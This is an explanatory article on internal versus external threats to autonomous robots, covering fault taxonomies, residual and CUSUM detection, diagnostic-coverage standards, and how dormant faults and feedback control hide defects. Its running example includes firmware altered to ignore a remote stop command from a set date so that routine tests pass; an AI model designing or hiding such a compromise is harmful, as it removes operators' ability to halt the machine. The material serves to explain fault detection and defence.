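# Intrinsic and extrinsic threats to autonomous systems, and why internal faults are hard to detect from on board

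## What are intrinsic and extrinsic threats?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts with little or no human help. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, survey drones and some weapons. An extrinsic threat is a source of harm outside the system, such as an obstacle, bad weather or a radio jammer. An intrinsic threat is a source of harm inside it, such as a worn part, a software defect, a bad decision rule or hostile code. The distinction matters for safety mainly because intrinsic threats can be harder for the system to detect. Most of a robot's sensors face outwards, and a problem inside the robot may affect the same sensors and computers needed to detect it.

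A delivery robot carrying parcels along city pavements could face four threats on one trip. A kerb on its route is too high for its wheels. Someone in a parked van is jamming the GPS signals it uses to navigate. A worn bearing in one of its motors is adding friction to the wheel. Someone has also altered its firmware, the low-level software that drives the motors, so that from a certain date the robot will ignore its remote stop command.

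The kerb and the jammer are extrinsic threats, while the bearing and the firmware are intrinsic. An internal fault, such as the worn bearing, is an accidental defect in the system's hardware, software, data or learned model (the part of the software produced by training on examples). A compromise, such as the altered firmware, is a state in which an adversary has altered or controls part of the system. The difference matters for detection because only a compromise involves someone who may try to hide it.

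### The claim about intrinsic threats

*Post-Westgate SWAT* (Nyagudi, 2013), a monograph on autonomous weapons, proposes a general architecture for armed robots, with the September 2013 attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall as its main example. In a short passage on threats, it covers both the threats a system perceives around it and those "borne and created" by the system itself. It states, with little elaboration, that intrinsic threats are the most difficult to handle because in most cases the platform (the vehicle or robot) cannot detect them.

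Nyagudi cites no source and reports no test for this, although "in most cases" is a claim about frequency that only a count of cases could support. The monograph then lists eight characteristics for describing extrinsic threats, including how often an adversary can carry them out, from what distance and with what consequences, but it has no such list for intrinsic threats. The title page calls the monograph peer-reviewed, but it is self-published and names only one reader, an official at the Kenya Police Service's Directorate of Police Reforms.

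The claim is still worth testing, but its wording needs care. "Created" seems to cover more than broken parts. Elsewhere Nyagudi lists five kinds of interference that should worry a weapons engineer most: hardware malfunctions, computational errors, inadequate preloaded heuristics (the decision rules that the designers install), jamming and hacking. A robot whose parts all work can still create a danger itself by following a bad rule. The claim also concerns only what the platform can detect. An operator or another machine might detect the same fault, and Nyagudi wants weapons to report malfunctions to a command centre. The claim also cannot mean that self-checks are useless, because the same monograph includes self-diagnostic modules in the basic equipment and adds a redundant design meant to outvote faulty units.

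### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) had already set out a much more rigorous vocabulary, which grew out of a joint committee of two computing bodies, set up in 1980. It defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities (hardware, software, people, the physical world), which make up its environment. The system boundary is the frontier between the two. The system's service is what it does, as its users perceive it.

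Three further terms describe how things go wrong:

- A *failure* is the event in which the service departs from correct service.
- An *error* is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. The total state takes in stored information, computation and communication as well as physical condition.
- A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

The delivery robot's worn bearing is the fault. While the robot is parked in its depot overnight, the wear produces no error, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. When the robot sets off in the morning, one wheel turns slightly slower than commanded. If the robot calculates its position from the commanded speeds, its stored position drifts from the true one. That wrong value is an error, and it is latent until something detects it. The error causes a failure, visible to the customer, when the robot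 leaves a parcel at the wrong door.

Many errors never cause a failure. The robot may overwrite the wrong position at its next good satellite reading, or a second source of the same information may keep the error from reaching the service. A record of failures will therefore understate the number of faults in a fleet. A self-check that looks for errors will also miss a dormant fault, even when the check works correctly, because the fault is producing no errors. Avižienis and colleagues note that most internal faults move back and forth between dormant and active. They add that in large software, most of the remaining development faults become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which engineers then struggle to reproduce.

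Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, which its written specification may describe badly. Suppose the specification sets a top speed that turns out to be dangerous near a school. The robot can comply fully with the specification and still fail, and a self-check that compares its behaviour with the specification will not detect the failure. People may recognise the fault only from its consequences.

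In self-detection, a system detects its own fault using its own sensors and computers. In detection by others, another robot, an operator or an outside monitor detects the fault. Many detectors rely on a residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted by a model of the healthy system. If the model predicts that the motor will draw three amps and the sensor reads four, the residual is one amp. A detector can give a false alarm when there is no fault, or it can miss a fault, which is called a missed detection. (Avižienis and colleagues frame both in terms of failures, and call a failure that passes without a warning "unsignaled".) Diagnosis follows detection and identifies which component is at fault. The extra amp may come from the bearing, mud packed around the wheel or a current sensor that reads high.

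Engineers often fit two or three units for the same job so that one can cover for another. A common-mode fault defeats this arrangement because a single cause makes several units fail in the same way. For example, two navigation computers that run the same program share its bugs, so they will calculate the same wrong position, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

### How outside threats get in

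The boundary is one of eight viewpoints from which Avižienis and colleagues classify faults. Others include whether nature or a person caused the fault, whether the person meant harm, and whether the fault arose during development or in use. Eight two-way choices would give 256 combinations, of which they judge 31 likely. They divide deliberate harm into malicious logic and intrusion attempts. Malicious logic covers all hostile code, including Trojan horses and logic bombs that someone builds in during development, and viruses and worms that arrive while the system is in use. Intrusion attempts come from outside and may use physical means. In one of their examples, someone heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until it makes errors that defeat the software's security.

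The taxonomy classifies the altered firmware by how it got into the robot. If a corrupt supplier installed it, it is a development fault, present inside the robot from its first day. If it came in through a hacked update, it is an external fault, because the taxonomy counts every fault that arises from the system's interaction with its surroundings during use as external. In both cases the hostile code ends up in the robot's memory and poses the same problem for a self-check. The word "compromise" covers both histories, so it is more useful for discussing detection.

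Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. One example is an unchecked buffer, a piece of memory that accepts more data than it can hold, which an attacker can overflow to take control. They compare an intruder who exploits such a flaw to radiation that "exploits" a lack of shielding. In their main definitions, an external fault can cause an error only if a vulnerability is already present. Later in the paper, they write only that external faults usually need one. The weaker version seems better, because a lorry would crush any delivery robot, and if the robot's lack of armour counted as an internal fault, the term would no longer exclude anything.

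Even the weaker version undermines a neat division of threats into intrinsic and extrinsic. The jammer stops the delivery robot because the robot has no other way to navigate, and the kerb damages it because the image-recognition software misses kerbs in the rain. Each accident has both an extrinsic and an intrinsic cause, so an investigator who classifies it as one or the other has chosen which cause to count. Anyone comparing how often the two kinds of threat cause harm must first decide how to make that choice. The sequence can also start with a dormant internal fault that outside conditions later activate, as when a bearing that runs well enough in June seizes on the first cold night of winter.

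### Where to draw the boundary

Whether a fault is internal or external also depends on what one takes the system to be. Suppose the delivery robot's camera has a cracked lens. The crack is an internal fault for the robot as a whole, but an external one for the planner, the program that chooses the path, because the camera is part of the planner's environment. Avižienis and colleagues use this distinction to explain how faults spread. The crack causes an error within the camera. When the error reaches the images that the camera delivers, the camera has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the planner that receives them. The planner then computes a path through a lamp post. If the robot follows the path, the robot fails too, and its failure is an external fault for the company's dispatch system.

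The system's boundary can also be drawn more widely. Avižienis and colleagues place GPS, communication links and power supplies in the environment, as infrastructure that the system uses. This works for a robot that does its own computing, but less well for the weapons that Nyagudi describes, which would send their hardest computations to a command centre because they cannot carry enough computing power. A fault in the command centre's computer is extrinsic if the system is defined as the vehicle alone, but intrinsic if the definition includes that computer.

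Where a system's boundary is drawn affects what counts as self-detection. Many robots carry a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, next to the camera. If the lidar readings indicate a post where the camera image shows open pavement, comparing the two can reveal that one is wrong. This is self-detection if the system is the whole robot, but detection by others if the system is only the camera. A designer could make an "undetectable" fault self-detectable by redrawing the boundary to include whatever monitor detects it. A claim about what a system can detect in itself therefore means little unless it specifies the boundary. Nyagudi appears to use "platform" to mean the whole vehicle and everything it carries, which is the sensible boundary for a question about detection from on board.

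### Exogenous and endogenous

More recent work often uses "exogenous" for outside threats and "endogenous" for inside ones. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the weak points of AI systems that act through a physical body, such as robots and self-driving cars. Its exogenous class includes changing surroundings, physical tampering, network attacks, accidents while working alongside people, and adversarial inputs, which are small changes to an image or a sound that make a learned model misread it. Its endogenous class includes sensor failures, mechanical wear and software flaws. A third class, "inter-dimensional", covers cases in which an outside factor acts on an inside weakness, such as a cyberattack that exploits a software flaw or heat and humidity that speed up wear.

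The extra, mixed class acknowledges the chain that Avižienis and colleagues described, but it is hard to separate from the other two. If outside faults usually need a vulnerability, most exogenous threats should belong in the mixed class. Xing and colleagues nevertheless classify attacks through default passwords as exogenous, although a default password is a weakness of the machine. They also list sensor failures in self-driving cars as both exogenous and endogenous, citing the same source for the resulting accidents. The labels are good enough for organising a survey but not for counting incidents.

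Xing and colleagues also describe endogenous risks as "often more predictable", which seems to contradict Nyagudi's view. They give no figures for this either. The two statements are compatible because prediction and detection are different. A manufacturer may know from wear tests roughly what share of its bearings will fail within a year, but a given robot may still have no way to detect that its own bearing is about to fail.

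Research on robot swarms (large groups of simple robots with no central controller) uses "endogenous" and "exogenous" in another sense. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, call detection endogenous when a robot finds faults in itself and exogenous when robots find faults in one another. Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, call this distinction the "scope" of detection. The review *Resilient robot teams* (2022) defines the terms in the same way, and *Bugs with Features* (2025), on robots that move as a group by sight, uses "endogenous" only for self-monitoring. If a robot notices that its neighbour's wheel has jammed, Xing and colleagues would call the weakness endogenous, while Tarapore and colleagues would call the detection exogenous.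 The terms "self-detection" and "detection by others" avoid this confusion.

The swarm literature draws one more line that affects how far its results reach. Carminati and colleagues separate malfunctioning robots from adversarial ones, which they call Byzantine, and their method deals with malfunctions only. A good detection rate in such work is evidence about internal faults and says little about compromises. ("Byzantine" has a second meaning as well: Avižienis and colleagues use it for any failure that looks different to different users, whether or not anyone intended it.)

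### Threats the designer has listed

Work on extrinsic threats usually assumes that the designer knows what the threats are, which makes them look manageable. In *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) set out to have robots protect themselves from thieves and vandals the way prey animals evade predators. They explicitly assume that a hazard analysis has already listed the possible threats, and that the designers have given the robot the sensors and processing to detect them in time.

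Their test was a simulation in which a drone chases a delivery rover. The rover computes a risk score from three cues about the drone and one about itself:

total risk = 0.25 × distance risk + 0.25 × sound risk + 0.25 × speed risk + 0.25 × battery risk

As the score passes successive thresholds, the rover can flee, flee in a zigzag or look for a hiding place. In many of the configurations Chiu and colleagues tried, these responses increased the gap between drone and rover, and in some instances the drone never caught up. The simulation favours the rover, though, because it derives the drone's loudness from its distance and its speed from the change in distance, so all three outside cues come from one number. The scenario also specifies in advance both the threat and the means of detecting it.

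The inside of the rover gets much less attention. Battery charge is the only internal factor in the risk score that could reflect the rover's physical condition, and the formula calculates it from the battery's capacity and an assumed steady rate of discharge, so a cell that was losing capacity early would not show up. The hazard table lists hacking as an environmental threat with a high risk rating, and in the simulated scenario the rover responds by fleeing. Fleeing makes sense while the attacker is still trying to get in from a distance, but it doesn't help if somebody has already altered the firmware. The rover would then be computing its risk score with software that an adversary may control.

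A list of extrinsic threats can also have gaps. Nyagudi warns programmers about adversaries who turn an apparently innocent object into a weapon. A robot's camera may record such an object, but the robot will not treat it as a threat if no designer thought of it. A designer can also list internal faults. The general formula of Chiu and colleagues allows any number of internal factors, which could include the motor's vibration or the current it draws. The designer would first have to think of the bearing, and then find a measurement that changes when it wears.

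## How does a robot check itself for faults?

A robot can detect an internal fault only if the fault changes something the robot measures. To respond to such a fault, the robot must observe the affected states and estimate what has failed, according to *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (Alexis, 2020). The designer also needs a rule for deciding when a measurement indicates a fault. The simplest rules compare one reading with a fixed limit, while the most demanding compare the robot's current behaviour with a record of its healthy behaviour.

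### Limits, heartbeats and built-in tests

A range check compares a reading with fixed limits. The delivery robot might cut power to a motor that passes 90 °C, or reject a distance of minus four metres from its lidar. The check needs no model of the robot and very little computing power, and it works well for some common faults, such as an overheating motor, a broken wire or a dead sensor whose output falls outside the possible range. A related check flags readings that never change. Real sensors are slightly noisy, so a value that repeats exactly for several seconds often means the sensor has frozen.

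Even range checks are easy to leave out. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) found that each program in ROS 2, a widely used software framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages, had to do its own checks on the values it received. They recommended building the permitted ranges into the messages.

In a heartbeat check, each program sends a short signal at regular intervals, and a watchdog, usually a separate timer, restarts the program or stops the robot if the signal does not arrive on time. With ten heartbeats a second, a watchdog can detect a crashed program in well under a second. A basic watchdog checks only that the signal arrives before a deadline, so it misses a program that is stuck in a loop but still sending heartbeats. Better versions also reject signals that arrive too early, or check that the program has run its steps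 in the right order.

Built-in tests operate a part and check its response. At start-up, the robot can write known patterns to its memory and read them back. It can compute a checksum (a short number derived from longer data) of its stored program and compare the result with a recorded value. It can send a brief pulse down a control line to see whether the pulse reaches the other end. These tests can find some dormant faults because the tests activate them. For example, a damaged memory cell will fail a memory test even if no program has used it yet.

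However, many built-in tests interfere with normal operation, so the delivery robot cannot test its emergency brake halfway across a road. IEC (1999) is the final draft of part 2 of IEC 61508, a general International Electrotechnical Commission standard for safety-related electronics. It states that some tests should not run at certain times because they could disturb the system, and it allows designers no credit for a test in those cases.

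### Comparing sensors

Some faults produce readings that are wrong but plausible. If one compass gives a heading of 90 degrees and another gives 130, a range check will accept both, but comparing them shows that at least one is wrong. With a third compass, the robot can take a majority vote and ignore the one that disagrees. Voting works well against a single bad sensor but not against a common-mode fault, such as a strong magnet in one of the parcels that shifts all three readings together.

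A robot can also compare sensors of different kinds. For example, it can compare the speed of its wheels with the speed it calculates from GPS. A large difference may mean that a wheel is slipping, a wheel sensor has failed or the GPS reading is wrong. Using different kinds of sensor makes a common-mode fault less likely, but the robot has to allow for their different errors and delays.

### Testing residuals, step by step

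Many quantities on a robot have only one sensor. The model behind a residual can then take the place of the missing second sensor. For a wheel motor that should draw 3 amps while its sensor reads 4, the test works as follows:

1. The software predicts the 3 amps from the commanded speed and the load.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the measurement, which leaves a residual of 1 amp.
3. It scales the residual by the noise. On healthy robots, the residual has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical spread) of 0.2 amps, so the scaled residual is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.
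4. It compares the scaled residual with a threshold. If the threshold is 3, the robot raises an alarm.
5. It looks at the pattern of several residuals to isolate the faulty component.

For the last step, suppose the robot also computes residuals for wheel speed and motor temperature. If the current sensor has started to read high, only the current residual will grow. If the bearing has worn, the motor has to work harder, so the current and temperature will rise above their predicted values and the wheel will turn more slowly than predicted. If all three residuals change, a faulty current sensor is unlikely to be the cause. But mud packed around the wheel would produce the same pattern as a worn bearing, so the robot cannot tell the two apart from these three residuals.

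Drones routinely use residual tests. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot navigates with a Kalman filter, a program that continuously estimates the vehicle's position and motion, predicts the next measurement, and corrects the estimate when the measurement arrives. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* calls the residual between the predicted position and the GPS position an "innovation". The autopilot turns each innovation into a test ratio. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the filter rejects a sensor's data when the ratio exceeds 1, and values below 0.3 are typical in flight when the sensor data are good.

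Rejecting the GPS reading is a mistake if the fault is in another sensor used to make the prediction. PX4, another open-source autopilot, can deal with some of these cases by running several filters in parallel, each with a different combination of sensors. With two inertial units (which measure acceleration and rotation) and two magnetometers (electronic compasses), it can run four filters, one for each pairing. If one inertial unit develops a fault, the two filters that use it should match their measurements less closely than the other two. PX4 uses this comparison to detect and isolate saturated sensors, stuck data and sudden changes in an inertial unit's bias.

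The same method also works for whole tasks. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (Chen, Aijaz and Deng, 2026) describes software that detects faults in factory tasks by monitoring changes in the spatial relationships between objects. If a robot arm should be holding a cup but the cup is still on the table, something has gone wrong. However, the system, which was tested in simulation, relies on a camera that views the workspace from outside the robot, so the arm does not detect the fault itself.

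### Choosing the threshold

Noise will occasionally push a healthy robot's residual past the threshold. A low threshold therefore causes false alarms, while a high one delays detection. The size of this trade-off is easy to calculate if the scaled residual consists of independent Gaussian noise (random errors that follow the bell curve, with each error unrelated to the last) and the robot takes ten readings a second, or 36,000 an hour:

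false alarms per hour = 36,000 × probability that noise alone exceeds the threshold

With a threshold of 3 standard deviations in either direction, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.0027 per reading, which gives 97 false alarms an hour, more than any operator would tolerate. With a threshold of 5 standard deviations, the probability falls to about 0.00000057, or one false alarm in about two days for a single residual. A robot with 50 independent residuals would still have about one false alarm an hour.

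If a fault adds a constant bias of 2 standard deviations to the residual, the noise has to add another 3 in the same direction for the residual to pass a threshold of 5. This happens about once in 741 readings, so the average wait is 74 seconds, and about one wait in twenty lasts longer than 220 seconds. With a threshold of 3, the average wait would be 0.6 seconds.

Whether 74 seconds matters depends on what the fault can do in the meantime. At 1.5 metres a second, the delivery robot would cover 111 metres in that time. For equipment that works continuously and has no backup, IEC requires the interval between tests plus the time to reach a safe state to be shorter than the time between the failure and the accident it could cause. The time before an accident can be very short. Chen and colleagues cite about 200 milliseconds before contact in a robot collision, compared with an average human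 reaction time of about 500 milliseconds.

### Accumulating evidence

The test above judges each reading separately, so a hundred slightly high readings in a row count for no more than one. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. After each reading, the software updates a running total:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + scaled residual − k)

The robot raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h. A second sum tracks negative residuals in the same way. While the robot has no fault, subtracting the allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero. If a fault adds a bias of 2 to the residuals and k is 1, the sum grows by an average of 1 with each reading.

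Engineers compare such tests by their average run length, which SAS, a statistics software company, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. The designer chooses h and k to make this number large for a healthy system and small for a faulty one. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, the documentation for another statistics package, recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift. JMP also compares a CUSUM test (with k = 0.5 and h = 5) with a single-reading test at 3 standard deviations. At ten readings a second, its figures correspond to these average times before an alarm:

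| Constant bias, in standard deviations | Single-reading test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 37 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 0.25 | 28 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 0.5 | 16 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| 1 | 4.4 seconds | 1.0 seconds |

The CUSUM test has fewer false alarms and still detects all of these biases sooner. The advantage is much greater at the low false-alarm rates that a working robot needs. With k = 1 and h = 6.7, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm in two days, the same as the single-reading test with a threshold of 5. The CUSUM test then detects the bias of 2 standard deviations in about 0.7 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for the single-reading test.

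However, this CUSUM test reacts slightly later to large faults, because the sum needs time to build up. A simple threshold test set at 5 standard deviations will usually catch a sudden bias of 6 on the first reading, while the CUSUM test will usually need a second reading, a tenth of a second later. Designers can avoid this delay by running both tests.

Errors in the model are a more serious problem, because the test accumulates them along with evidence of a fault. If the model is wrong by a constant half a standard deviation, the same CUSUM test gives a false alarm about every nine minutes, while the single-reading test gives one about every eight hours. Noise that is not independent has a similar effect. A stretch of cobbles may push many successive current readings in the same direction, and the test adds each one to the sum as if it were independent evidence. The textbook formula therefore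 makes h too low, and engineers have to set it from recordings of real journeys. Neither test can detect a fault that leaves the residual unchanged.

### Learning what is normal

Writing an accurate model of a whole robot is difficult. An anomaly detector can instead learn from recordings of healthy operation and flag whatever differs from them. It can detect unusual combinations of readings even when each reading is within its limits. For example, a high motor current is normal on a hill, but the same current on a level road may indicate a worn bearing.

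Gupta and colleagues distinguish between data points that are extreme, isolated from the rest of the data, or inconsistent with a trusted model. They give the example of an auditor who examines a very large organisation. Its income and tax bill are both extreme, but the ratio between them is ordinary, so the auditor sees nothing abnormal. A general-purpose algorithm with no knowledge of finance would have to discover that the ratio is what matters. Finding the relationships that matter is much harder in a robot because it has so many measurements.

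Gupta and colleagues built a basic detector and tested it on a Turtlebot 2, a low-cost research robot running ROS 2. The detector used only the times at which the robot's programs sent messages. From these it could work out, for instance, how often each kind of message appeared and which kinds tended to follow one another. They drove the robot along set paths and introduced jerky changes of direction, controller disconnections, odd routes and varying speeds. The detector caught the anomalies 70% of the time.

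This figure is difficult to interpret. Gupta and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and a detector that raised alarms at random 70% of the time would catch just as many anomalies. Most of the anomalies also came from the way the robot was driving, and only the disconnected controller resembles a component fault. A detector that sees only message times would also miss a sensor that sends wrong values on schedule. The study is better evidence of how hard it was to install a detector at all. It lists five limits of ROS 2:

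- A program that only received messages could not obtain a list of the message channels. It had to send messages as well.
- The researchers could find no easy way to reach the underlying communication layer from Python, the programming language they were using.
- Recording every message to disk made the system hang and lose messages.
- The standard recording tool did not pick up channels that appeared after it had started.
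- No simple tool converted the recordings into common data formats.

The lost messages matter most for self-detection, because in that case the monitoring disrupted the system it was supposed to monitor. These findings apply to ROS 2 as it was in 2018, when it was changing rapidly, and some are inconveniences that later releases could easily fix. Limited computing power is a more general problem. Gupta and colleagues note that some detectors need more computing power than a robot can carry, but running them on an outside computer makes the robot dependent on a communication link.

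Many anomalies are not failures. A robot may often behave unusually when nothing is wrong, and the resulting alarms tire its operators and reduce their trust in it. The usual remedy is to adjust how often or how long an alarm must occur before the operator sees it, which can also hide a real fault that appears only once. Gupta and colleagues suggest training a simple model on the alarms that operators dismiss. This would reduce unnecessary alarms, but an operator who wrongly dismissed the early signs of a fault would train the model to hide them.

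### How much do self-checks cover?

Safety engineers summarise the performance of a system's self-checks as its diagnostic coverage. A dangerous failure is one that stops a safety function from working or otherwise makes the system less safe. Coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the self-checks detect:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ total rate of dangerous failures

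Suppose the delivery robot's motor controller has 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation: 500 in the power electronics, 300 in the current sensor and 200 in the processor. The self-checks detect 495 of the power electronics failures, 270 of the sensor failures and 120 of the processor failures. The coverage is 885 ÷ 1,000, or 88.5%, and the other 115 failures go undetected. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run ten hours a day would have about one undetected dangerous failure every two and a half years.

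IEC defines low, medium and high coverage as 60%, 90% and 99%. A claim of low coverage for a sensor requires the tests to detect a stuck reading, while medium coverage also requires them to detect drift and oscillation. The standard limits what designers can claim for each technique:

| Self-check | Highest coverage a designer can claim |
|---|---|
| Watchdog with only a latest time | 60% |
| Watchdog with an earliest and a latest time | 90% |
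| Monitoring both the timing and the order of program steps | 99% |
| Processor self-test with a limited number of patterns | 60% |
| Temperature sensor, for ventilation and heating faults | 90% |
| Comparison of two processors' outputs | 99% |

These limits come from the first edition. The current edition dates from 2010. IEC (2025), a draft of the third edition, keeps the annex on calculating coverage and adds requirements for diagnostic functions. According to IEC (2026), voting closes on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

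ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, uses two related measures. One is the single-point fault metric, the share of the safety-related hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot lead directly to a dangerous failure on their own, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism covers them. The 2018 edition sets targets of 90%, 97% and 99% for safety levels B, C and D, with D the strictest. Because this metric also counts harmless faults, a score of 99% is easier to reach than 99% diagnostic coverage.

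The latent-fault metric covers faults that cause harm only in combination with another fault. A dead watchdog, for example, causes no trouble until the processor it monitors crashes. The metric excludes faults that can cause harm on their own and measures the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that are harmless, detected by the system or noticed by the driver. Its targets are 60%, 80% and 90% for the same three levels. ISO is revising this standard too. *Road vehicles* is a working draft to replace the 2018 part on hardware, and ISO has issued a draft third edition of the part on software.

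All these percentages depend on which faults the analyst has listed. To calculate coverage, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail, estimates how often each failure happens and judges what share the self-checks will detect. IEC acknowledges that nobody can list every physical cause of failure in complex hardware. If a connector in the motor controller corroded in a way nobody had considered, it might add 200 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. The documented coverage would still be 88.5%, but the true coverage would be 885 ÷ 1,200, or about 74%, and undetected dangerous failures would be almost three times as frequent as the analyst believes.

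The standard therefore also requires periodic proof tests, in which people look for the dangerous faults that the automatic tests have missed. Coverage applies only to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out transistor, and not to software defects or sabotage. IEC states that part 2 of the standard sets no requirements of its own for malicious action, apart from the hazard analysis. A motor controller with 99% coverage could still be running the altered firmware that makes the delivery robot ignore its stop command.

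## How can a fault leave the robot's measurements looking normal?

A fault can leave the robot's measurements looking normal for three reasons. The fault may be dormant and have no effect yet, a feedback controller may compensate for it, or the sensors may give the same readings as a healthy robot in some other position or condition. A robot can often find a dormant or compensated fault by measuring something else, but no analysis can find a fault that leaves every available reading consistent with a healthy robot.

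### Dormant faults

In *ROBODX*, Dan (2026) put known faults into the navigation software of a simulated two-wheeled robot and asked AI models to repair it. Because Dan had placed every fault, he could count how many remained after a repair, which nobody can do with real defects. To pass, a repaired robot had to drive correctly on 21 test missions that the model never saw. The software also had to pass unit tests (checks on individual pieces of code) and produce the same path when the whole simulated world was shifted and rotated.

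One task had two faults. The first lowered the heading gain, which sets how hard the controller steers the robot back towards its route, from 2.0 to 0.2. On its own, this makes the robot fail six of the 21 missions. The second fault deleted a cap on the speed command and causes no failures on its own. With both faults, the robot fails 16 missions.

The cap matters only while the robot is turning. The controller sets a speed in proportion to the distance to the next waypoint, caps it at the robot's rated 0.6 metres a second, and then lowers it if the robot is pointing the wrong way. Suppose the initial speed is 3 metres a second and the robot is far enough off course for the controller to halve its command. With the cap, the command goes from 3 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. Without it, the command goes from 3 to 1.5, and a later line of code limits it to 0.6, so the robot takes the turn at its full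 rated speed but never exceeds it. If the heading gain is correct, the robot turns so quickly that it still passes. If the gain is too low, the robot swings wide and misses waypoints.

Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, restored the gain but not the cap, and the robot passed every check. Across 50 tasks with two faults, 49 of its repairs passed, but only 17 removed both faults. In the other 32, the remaining fault was always what Dan calls a quiet fault, which makes missions fail only when the other fault is also present. Two other recent models, GPT 6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, removed both faults in about half of their passing repairs.

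The rate of 17 out of 49 is not an estimate of how often ordinary repairs leave a fault behind, because Dan chose two-fault tasks in which most of the failures needed both faults. The instructions also asked for minimal fixes. Of the 32 remaining faults, 18 were configuration constants whose correct values the documentation did not state, so a model could have understood the problem and still left the constant alone. Where the documentation described the correct form of every quiet fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 passing repairs. The survival of the quiet faults is more informative than the rate, because the checks found nothing wrong even though they used the simulator's exact record of the robot's motion, which no real robot has on board.

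Dan also hid the code and asked models to name the cause from measurements alone. Each model received a list of possible causes and a budget for tests. Opus named the cause on 32 of 44 tasks with one fault, but named both faults on only 10 of the 50 tasks with two. In the example above, it requested a run along a long straight, saw a peak speed of 0.6 metres a second and concluded that the cap was probably not missing. However, the later speed limit produces the same peak whether or not the cap is missing.

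In most cases the measurements contained enough information to identify the faults. A reference procedure that chose its tests at random, but had exact predictions of the simulator's output for each possible cause, named both faults on 47 of the 50 tasks. In 46 of Opus's 52 wrong answers, anyone with those predictions could have identified the true cause from the tests Opus had already run. Opus was right on every task when Dan let it get these predictions from the simulator. In the speed-cap example, the robot finishes its first mission in 20 seconds with the low gain alone and 22 seconds with both faults, but the difference reveals the second fault only to someone who knows that the low gain alone would take exactly 20 seconds.

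This would be harder for a real robot, because its journey times vary for many harmless reasons and its model of itself is never exact. Part of Opus's difficulty may have come from the instructions, which did not mention that a cause could consist of two faults. Even so, the full set of 27 tests could distinguish "no fault" from "missing cap alone", two of the twelve possible causes in the example. This suggests that a dormant fault may leave small traces that could be detected with a sufficiently accurate model.

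Dormant faults are especially common in safeguards. Speed caps, timeouts and emergency stops do nothing until something else goes wrong, so losing one changes nothing in normal use. Another of Dan's faults makes the software give too little weight to the compass. The robot drives correctly as long as its gyro (which measures how fast it turns) is accurate, and it gets lost only if the gyro also develops a fault. ISO's latent-fault metric covers hardware faults of this kind. Finding them by testing combinations takes many tests, because the 143 kinds of fault in Dan's generator make 10,153 possible pairs and 477,191 possible sets of three.

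An attacker can design a compromise to stay dormant. The delivery robot's altered firmware will start ignoring the remote stop command on a certain date. Until then, the robot will stop when told to, so every weekly test of the command will pass.

### How feedback hides a fault

Most robots use feedback control, in which the controller measures the result of its command and corrects any error. A controller with integral action adds up the error over time and keeps adjusting the command until the error disappears. This lets a robot hold its speed when it climbs a hill, but also when a motor is failing.

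Suppose the delivery robot should travel at 1.5 metres a second, and measure the motor command in units such that a healthy motor on level ground turns a command of 1.5 into a speed of 1.5. Then, once the speed has settled:

speed = effectiveness × command

A healthy motor has an effectiveness of 1. If the motor loses 20% of its effectiveness, a command of 1.5 produces only 1.2 metres a second. The integral controller then raises the command until the speed returns to 1.5 metres a second, which happens at a command of 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = 1.875, 25% higher than before.

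A simpler, proportional controller sets the command to a fixed multiple of the current error. It never removes the error completely, but it still hides most of the fault. The table uses a multiple of 9:

| Controller | Speed before the fault | Speed after the fault | Change in command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command, no feedback | 1.50 m/s | 1.20 m/s | none |
| Proportional | 1.35 m/s | 1.32 m/s | +22% |
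| Integral | 1.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s | +25% |

If the motor fails suddenly, the speed dips until the controller compensates, and a fast detector may notice the dip. Gradual wear produces almost no dip. If the same 20% loss develops over 1,000 hours and the controller takes about a second to correct an error, the speed will run low by less than one part in ten million, which is too little for any speed sensor on a delivery robot to measure.

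In *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (2013), Sconyers, Lee and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulated autonomous hovercraft with two thrusters. They recorded the thrust commands of a healthy hovercraft as it steered through five target points, then replayed those commands without feedback and with 20% less thrust from the left motor. The hovercraft missed its targets, and the problem was obvious by the second one. With feedback switched on, it reached all of them despite the same fault. This is one fault in one simulation, but it agrees with the arithmetic above and with the general result in control theory that feedback makes a system's output less sensitive to changes in its components.

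Sconyers and colleagues explain that a controller cannot distinguish such a fault from a disturbance like a gust of wind, because it receives only the error and both produce an error. The controller therefore works to remove the fault's effect as it would a disturbance's. Better control makes fault detection harder because it leaves less evidence of the fault in the controlled quantity.

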